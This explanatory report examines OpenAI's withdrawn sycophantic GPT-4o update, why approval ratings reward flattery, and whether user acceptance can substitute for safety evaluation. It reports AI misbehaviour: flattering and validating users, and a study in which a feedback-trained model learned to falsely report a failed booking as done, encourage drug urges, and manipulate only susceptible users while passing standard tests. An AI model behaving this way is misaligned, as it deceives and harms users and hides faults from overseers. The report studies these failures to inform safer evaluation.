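OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is unusual because the company itself has said that users' approval decided the launch. OpenAI released the update although some of its expert testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI has reasons to describe its own mistakes kindly, but reporters who later interviewed its employees told much the same story.

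### How the update passed review

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

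The finished model then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
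| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users can get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also did not tell its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone.

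OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and satisfied users against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over those impressions, or "vibe checks".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of a ChatGPT update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too quick to praise. By then, OpenAI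 had come to treat the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One had jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal and got the reply that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

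The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who pointed to the system prompt instead. But OpenAI still withdrew the model after changing the prompt, so the prompt was probably not the only cause.

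### Why approval can reward flattery

A thumbs-up means that somebody liked an answer. People like accurate answers when they can recognize them, but they also like to hear that they are right. Suppose the claims handler tells her chatbot that she thinks a policy excludes a claim, and the chatbot agrees and praises her eye for detail. She may well click thumbs-up, months before anyone discovers that the policy covered the claim.

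Some invented figures show when flattery wins. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of answers in which they notice no error and 20 per cent of answers in which they notice one. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of errors that users notice, and f the number of percentage points that flattery adds to approval. Then:

approval = 80 − 60 × e × d + f

| Version | Wrong answers | Gain from flattery | Approval if users notice a fifth of errors | Approval if users notice every error |
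|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | None | 78.8% | 74% |
| Flattering | 20% | 5 points | 82.6% | 73% |

The flattering version makes twice as many mistakes, but it gets higher approval unless users notice more than five in six of its mistakes. In the 100-claim example, the handler caught one in five. A developer that used an A/B test to choose between these versions would pick the worse one, and a developer that trained a model on the same ratings would gradually make it more like that version.

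In April 2025, OpenAI trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested whether users liked it. The test could have caught many other faults, but a good result was poor evidence that the model had not become more flattering, because more flattery would also have produced one.

Approval is still useful evidence where failures are easy to see. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

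Some evidence suggests that users' approval of GPT-4o had risen without a matching rise in its ability well before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), attributes a large increase in ChatGPT's daily users to training on their feedback. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to passages from the article that ziyunli quotes, ChatGPT asked people to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because GPT-4o was so popular, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

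### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

The best evidence on what users reward comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts included general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

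On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which seems to mean a gap of 49 percentage points. In general advice, people endorsed 39 per cent of actions and the gap was 48, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. In the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers used only posts whose writers other users had blamed.

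The percentages leave out answers that took no clear side, which left a typical model with 885 of its 3,027 general-advice answers. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The models are also old by now. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o was already siding with users months before OpenAI added the thumbs signal, so that signal can't be the only source of the problem.

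The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The preprint had reported two of them, with 1,604 people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, on the side that Reddit users had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. These are the differences between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones:

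| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, in warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats the difference was 9 per cent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. Those participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. An A/B test with thousands of users could easily detect differences this large, and the chatbot that left people less willing to apologise would score higher.

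In the live chats, however, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people may have preferred the flattering chatbot mainly because the other one scolded them, and people might have preferred a tactful, balanced chatbot to either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel surer of themselves.

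Most of these results are also intentions people stated after a single conversation. The closest thing to behaviour was the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. The study did not track whether participants returned to the chatbot, but the reports about HH and the "wow" bump suggest that real users returned more often to versions of ChatGPT that flattered them.

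People who knew that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than the same reply from a supposed human, but it changed their judgement just as much. The experiment with banners above a chatbot found that warning labels also did little to reduce this kind of influence.

### What happens when a model learns from ratings alone

OpenAI's thumbs signal was one of many signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns only from ratings. They took a small model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations those users rated especially good or bad. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

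In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described urges, such as to take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, so it learned to encourage those urges.

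The model could also learn to single out susceptible users. When only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Average ratings would not show a developer the problem, because the users it misled also rated it highly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change too, which suggests that adding a sycophancy test to OpenAI's launch process might not have been enough.

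Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data. This worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

AI models played all the users in this study, and the researchers built settings so that harmful answers could earn approval. In one setting, which they describe as unrealistic, users who took harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The results show that training can teach a model to give harmful answers when ratings reward them, but not how often real users' ratings do.

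### Warmth can make a model less accurate

A developer may cause similar problems just by making a chatbot friendlier, which many users want. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which another AI had rewritten the answers to be warmer. The rewritten answers were supposed to contain the same facts.

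The warm models gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, and were worse at resisting falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The increase was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief.

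To check that the cause was warmth and not retraining in general, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. Errors changed little or fell, ranging from 3 points worse to 13 points better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but that explained very little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

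Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which got worse at general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. OpenAI's review had a similar weakness, since its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and HH failed in how it treated ordinary ones.

Nobody in this study rated answers or chose between versions, so it is not direct evidence about user approval. It matters because developers that follow users' preferences may choose warmth and get the errors that come with it. Ibrahim and colleagues don't think this is inevitable. Companies may have better training methods than those used in the study, and a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together.

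In the imagined disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, how far a reply swayed people depended on whether it took their side, and friendly wording made no difference. A warm manner may therefore be fairly harmless, as long as the training that produces it doesn't also make the chatbot more likely to side with users.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

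- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models earlier;
- announce small updates as well as large ones, and explain their known limitations.

A statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

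OpenAI became more open about small changes, at least sometimes. Its *Model Release Notes*, for example, describe a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant's style. The company also stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of the model's bad behaviour.

The record on sycophancy itself is less consistent. In April 2025 OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

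GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, validated users less readily and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But many users were angry, partly because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day without warning (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Some cancelled their subscriptions. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that paying users had GPT-4o back within days. Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch, according to Roytburg (2025).

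OpenAI (2026) said that some of these users had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, so they were not necessarily asking for flattery. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. GPT-4o's users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February as planned. By then it had used their earlier feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

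Competition added to the pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Schechner and colleagues reported, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. That may be true, since a developer can combine ratings with other signals that limit the damage. But OpenAI was again relying more on user approval, seven months after giving it too much weight.

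### Users also exposed the fault

Defenders of early release can fairly reply that users caught the update's sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. Complaints made the problem clear within two days of the full release and led OpenAI to withdraw an update it had launched because users had reacted well to it.

In the A/B tests, however, OpenAI counted ratings and return visits, while after the launch people explained what was wrong and showed each other examples. Some may also have enjoyed the first flattering answer but grown tired of the flattery by the twentieth, which a rating of a single answer would not reveal.

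OpenAI's own testers had noticed something odd before the launch, so the first warning came before any complaints. Complaints are also a poor warning of milder flattery. HH was so extreme that people could make fun of it, but the March version stayed in use for about a month and then came back as HH's replacement.

The people most harmed by flattery are perhaps the least likely to complain, because they believe it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and it is unclear from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and a user who thinks ChatGPT has revealed a secret about the universe is more likely to give it a thumbs-up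 than to report a fault.

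## Can acceptance ever stand in for safety evaluation?

Users' approval misled OpenAI about its April update, but one bad launch doesn't prove that approval is always a poor guide. People decide for themselves whether many everyday products are safe enough, and some engineers and economists have argued that these choices reveal how much risk is acceptable. That argument works for some AI products, where mistakes are minor and users can see them, but not where the harm is rare, hidden or falls on somebody else.

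### Starr's argument from what people do

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr published the best-known version of the argument that acceptance can stand in for safety evaluation. He tried to work out from accident statistics how safe a technology has to be. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that he assumed society had already found a nearly ideal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, the risks people live with today show which risks they find acceptable. Economists call preferences inferred in this way "revealed preferences".

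Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages. He also estimated the risk of death from several other activities and put a money value on what each was worth to people. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main results:

- The risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. An activity that is twice as beneficial can therefore be eight times as dangerous.
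- People accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily, as skiers do, than when they have no choice.
- The death rate from disease seems to be a yardstick for other risks. As driving became safer, more people took it up, until its risk levelled off near that rate.

An AI developer could similarly argue that people who have used a chatbot for a year know what it is like and could have stopped on any day, so they must have judged it safe enough for them. A laboratory can estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but it takes a claims handler to judge whether saving an hour a day is worth that many mistakes to her.

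The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* similarly argues that people can reach "any level of perceived injury risk" by choosing among jobs and consumer goods. On this view, a regulator that demands more testing makes everyone pay for safety that some don't want.

Starr's figures changed a lot when Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to his data. They subtracted $2 an hour from miners' pay, because miners would earn a basic wage even if their work were safe, and the cubic relationship became roughly linear. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, it rose to about the sixth power, but that curve was based on only three points. Doubling the benefit would then make people accept about 3.5 times the voluntary risk and 64 times the involuntary risk, which is hard to believe.

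The estimates of benefit were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen's alternative method gave about $100. They also pointed out that more people may have taken up driving because incomes had risen, regardless of the accident rate. Starr had qualified his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly blamed later readers for treating those results almost as laws. Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they have some control over it.

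### What people say when someone asks them

Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 by asking people directly whether risks were acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and judged most of the risks too high. Their ratings of existing risks bore little relation to their ratings of benefits, though one would expect the two to be related if society had already balanced them.

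Starr was partly right, however, that people are willing to trade safety for benefits. When the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants would accept, riskier activities tended to be more beneficial. But people don't think that existing products and rules have made the trade well.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. Participants who rated risk gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Everyone then said how many times safer, if at all, each activity would have to be to be acceptable. The ends of each range below are the average answers of people who had first rated risks and those who had first rated benefits.

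| Activity | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 to 0.8 (could be riskier) |

Most Americans travel by car, yet these participants wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer. Someone who drives to work every day has shown only that she prefers driving to the alternatives, which may be a two-hour walk or no job. By contrast, participants thought smoking was one of the most dangerous activities on the list but saw little need to make it safer, perhaps because smokers choose it. Nobody could work out the size of either risk from the fact that people accept it.

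Survey answers have weaknesses too. Participants could ask for a safer car without having to pay for it, although the researchers did remind them that safety has a price. Participants also rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, though cars kill and injure many more people every year.

Even if Starr's cube rule were exactly right, acceptance would still be a poor substitute for safety evaluation. Under the rule, people accept more danger from things that benefit them more, so a very useful chatbot could be both more popular and more dangerous than a less useful one. The developer could infer from its popularity that users think the benefits are worth the risk, but a safety evaluation has to measure how much harm the chatbot could do.

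### Four premises and three products

For continued use to mean that a product is safe enough, users have to know the risks, have real alternatives, bear the harm themselves and notice it when it happens. How far this is true depends on the product:

| Premise | Spelling assistant | Companion chatbot used by a teenager | Model that could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users know the risks | Mostly | Probably not | An attacker may, but the victims don't |
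| They have real alternatives | Yes | Perhaps not, if the teenager is lonely | Victims never had a choice |
| They bear the harm | Mostly | Yes, with their families | No, it falls on the victims |
| They would notice it | Usually | Often not | Victims may not know that AI was involved |

A spelling assistant shows its corrections, so after a few weeks its user has a fair idea of how often it is wrong. She is less likely to know whether it sends what she writes to a company's servers. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every night may have heard that chatbots make things up, but he has no idea how often this one responds badly to someone who mentions self-harm.

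Publishing a system's risk figure might not help a user much. According to *Risk Within Reason*, people find it very hard to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Among a billion users, that is the difference between 100 people harmed and 10,000. Even the Cato Institute's essay reports that guards, watchmen and doorkeepers faced 14 times the risk of accidental death that fishermen did. Few people who took those jobs can have guessed that, so their choice is little evidence of how much danger they were willing to accept.

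People may use something they consider unsafe if they have nothing better. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance, meaning what people put up with, and ethical acceptability. People may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives. Someone using a spelling assistant can turn it off and open a dictionary. A teenager can also close an app he talks to, but that is harder if he feels he has nobody else to talk to.

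User acceptance can't stand in for safety evaluation of a model that could help an attacker, most clearly because the people harmed may not have accepted the risk. Suppose someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The attacker accepted the risk, and so in a sense did a million programmers who use the same model for honest work, but the patients didn't. Starr found that people tolerate far less risk when they have not chosen it, which weakens the developer's case. His estimate that tolerance differs by a factor of 1,000 is doubtful, but his method gives no basis for treating one person's choice as another's consent.

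Harm can also increase use. A teenager who stops seeing his friends has more time for a chatbot, and an attacker who breaks into a network with an AI system's help will probably keep using that system. A developer that judged safety by how many users stayed would count both users as evidence that its system was safe.

A defender of the argument could concede the cases of the teenager and the attacker and apply the argument only to products like the spelling assistant. That seems sensible, but most of the products that worry people are not much like spelling assistants. A general-purpose chatbot can involve all three cases at once, and its overall retention figures combine them.

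### What 10,000 unharmed users can prove

Even if every premise held, a trial could be too small to detect serious harm. Suppose a developer gives a new version to 10,000 users in an A/B test and none suffers serious harm. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the highest rate of harm still reasonably compatible with this result. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because no patient has yet had a particular complication.

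The rule follows from the earlier formula for meeting a rare failure, with p now the chance that a user comes to harm. Setting the chance that all n users escape at 5 per cent gives the largest p that would still produce a clean result one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 10,000 users and no cases, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. Among a billion users, that would be 300,000 people. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million users without a case.

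The calculation also assumes that the developer hears about every case, that test users resemble everyone else, and that harm appears before the test ends. If the developer hears about only a fifth of cases, the limit rises to 15 in 10,000, or 1.5 million people in a billion. A two-week test can't detect a dependence that takes three months to develop, however many people take part.

The 300,000 figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits out of caution can backfire when people base decisions on them. They recommend combining the result with whatever else is known. Suppose the previous version seriously harmed one user in 100,000, and the developer expects the new one to be similar. If the developer simply adds the 10,000 unharmed users to that record, its estimate becomes one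 in 110,000, or about 9,000 people among a billion instead of 10,000. This is far below 300,000, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the earlier record rather than the A/B test.

Comparing two versions is no easier. If the old version harms one user in 10,000 and the new one harms three in 10,000, a test with 10,000 people on each has about a 22 per cent chance of finding no more cases of harm with the new version than with the old. The same test could easily detect a small rise in the share of users who return the next day. A/B tests are therefore much better at measuring what attracts users than at detecting rare but serious harm.

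### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to reduce the remaining risk to a level that is "judged acceptable". That judgement doesn't depend on how many people use the system, but it raises a similar problem, because people can treat someone's decision to accept a risk as evidence that the system deserves trust.

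In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticised how the European Commission's draft law tried to increase trust in AI so that more people would use it. The Commission treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and developers would mostly judge that themselves, although they have a financial interest in selling the system. For many high-risk systems, they could choose whether to involve an outside auditor. When they did, they could pick the auditor and would pay for the audit, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

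Laux and colleagues object that a developer can't establish trustworthiness before a product goes on sale. In their view, it depends on repeated checks of both the system and the institution using it, and on people having a way to hold them to account. An official label could also raise trust without making the system safer. For example, people tend to trust a system more if a human is involved in its decisions, even if that human has little influence on the outcome.

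Their article concerns public services, where citizens often can't refuse to deal with an AI system, so the criticism applies less directly to a chatbot that people choose to use. None of the 33 empirical papers they reviewed had participants from the EU, so how Europeans would respond to such a label was largely guesswork.

One reply is that somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough, because no amount of work removes every risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, accept that these decisions involve values, but argue that the decisions can still be legitimate if they are reasonable and open, and if regulators and the people affected have a say. They criticise the draft Act instead for requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

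The same phrase had caused trouble in medical device law. The Commission took it to mean that manufacturers could not consider cost, and the industry group for the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop. Some consultants advised companies to keep their thinking about cost in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that an impossible standard can encourage companies to hide how they made their decisions, which does not earn trust.

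Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, read the law more favourably, though they were not answering Laux and colleagues. On their reading, people don't have time to investigate everything they rely on, so the Act divides that work among developers, the organisations that use AI, and public authorities. Its requirements stand in for a trustworthiness that users can't check. This describes well what a claims handler needs, since she will never test her chatbot herself. But the arrangement helps her only if the people doing the checking are competent and independent, which Laux and colleagues doubt.

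The final Act requires risk to be acceptable without fully explaining how to judge it, as van Lier and colleagues point out. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk. A company could fill that gap by pointing to its satisfied customers, but the customers of a firm that sells hiring software are employers, and most of the risk falls on applicants.

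### What acceptance data are good for

Developers still have good reasons to collect data on what users like and do, such as finding out whether people understand and use a product's safeguards. Suppose an AI agent asks for approval before it buys anything. If volunteers who review a mixture of good and bad purchases mostly click "yes" without reading, the safeguard offers little protection, however well the software works. An A/B test can help developers choose between two designs of the approval screen, as long as it measures how many bad purchases people stop rather than which screen they prefer.

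Complaints after release are useful, as when users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, but a lack of complaints proves little. Developers could learn more by also asking people who stopped using a product why they left, since those people no longer appear in its ratings.

The same fault does more damage in a popular product because it reaches more people, so popularity is a reason to test more thoroughly.

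Makers of medical devices already combine both kinds of evidence. The manufacturer of an insulin pump watches patients use it to see whether they misread the screen or set the wrong dose. Engineering tests and clinical evidence have to establish separately that the pump delivers the dose it displays, because a patient can find a pump easy to use even when it gives her too much insulin.

Usability tests are also usually small. If 15 patients all set the dose correctly, the true share who would get it wrong could still be as high as 18 per cent. Such a test is good at finding a confusing button, which may mislead several of the 15, but it can't measure how often a rare malfunction occurs. The manufacturer still needs the test, because even an accurate pump is dangerous if the patient can't work it.

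### When acceptance can carry weight

For an AI product, users' acceptance is reasonable evidence of safety when:

- the possible harm is minor and easy to put right;
- it happens often enough to show up among the people who have tried the product, and soon enough for them to connect it with the product;
- it falls on the users themselves, who are able to judge it and free to leave;
- the fault doesn't itself make people like the product more or use it more.

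Acceptance also goes out of date. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of unchanged playground equipment that has begun to burn children as summers get hotter. AI products change much faster than playgrounds, and a year of user satisfaction with one model is weak evidence about its replacement.

A developer could reasonably choose between two versions of a spelling assistant by counting how many corrections people undo, but it would have to check separately what happens to their letters. The claims handler's chatbot also needs two separate checks. Her ratings are good evidence of whether its letters are clear and polite, because she reads them and knows what a good letter looks like. To judge whether it describes the policy correctly, someone has to compare its answers with the policy.

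## What would make early release pay less?

In the game with two developers, releasing early paid because being first was worth 30 to a firm, while the added risk cost it only 10. Governments, courts and the companies themselves could change that result by making it less valuable to be first, making firms pay for more of the harm, preventing more incidents, or showing users which product is safer. By December 2026 people had proposed or tried all of these, but the evidence that they work for AI is thin:

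| What changes | Remedies | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from being first | Joint slowdowns, releases limited by governments | A few short delays of AI models |
| The share of harm the firm bears | Lawsuits and liability rules | Analogy with banks and drug companies, since the main AI suits are undecided |
| The probability of an incident | Independent tests, staged access, launch rules | A few AI launches that companies limited or stopped |
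| What users can see | Certificates and published scores | Experiments with simulated AI, and analogy with restaurants |

### Slowing down together

In the game, neither firm delays release on its own, because its rival would take its users. People in the industry have therefore looked for a way to slow all companies at once. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

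In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

A firm that broke such an agreement while its rival kept it would earn 65 instead of 45, so the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 20, and someone would have to notice the cheating. Amodei's plan therefore includes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman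 said OpenAI would follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. Embedded evaluators could discover that a company had cheated, but they couldn't punish it.

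Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could violate it. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

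On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies almost entirely on these public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) says the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers. Four plaintiffs are poor evidence of what most subscribers want, but the case shows that customers can demand compensation from companies that slow down.

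The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Many thought existing law could already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but wanted the competition agencies to give companies guidance on what they may do. Guidance would be quicker to issue than a new law and easier to withdraw.

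ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. But his government has not opposed every part of the plan. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

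A purely American slowdown would not bind Chinese developers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic". Amodei replies that countries could start with a narrower agreement, such as one that limits only how fast AI systems improve themselves. He thinks they would give up little strategic advantage by doing so.

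The best objection to a joint slowdown is that the companies proposing it stand to gain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the warnings came as cheaper Chinese models were eroding the American companies' lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules.

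A company can profit from an agreement that also makes the public safer, though. In the game, both firms earn more if both have to wait, and the public suffers less harm. The terms of an agreement therefore matter more than the companies' motives for supporting it. The leaders could use a speed limit they set themselves to stay ahead, but they would find it hard to use minimum tests against newcomers if a public body set those tests for every developer of very capable models. So far the leaders have publicly committed to evaluators and talks, but not to a binding limit.

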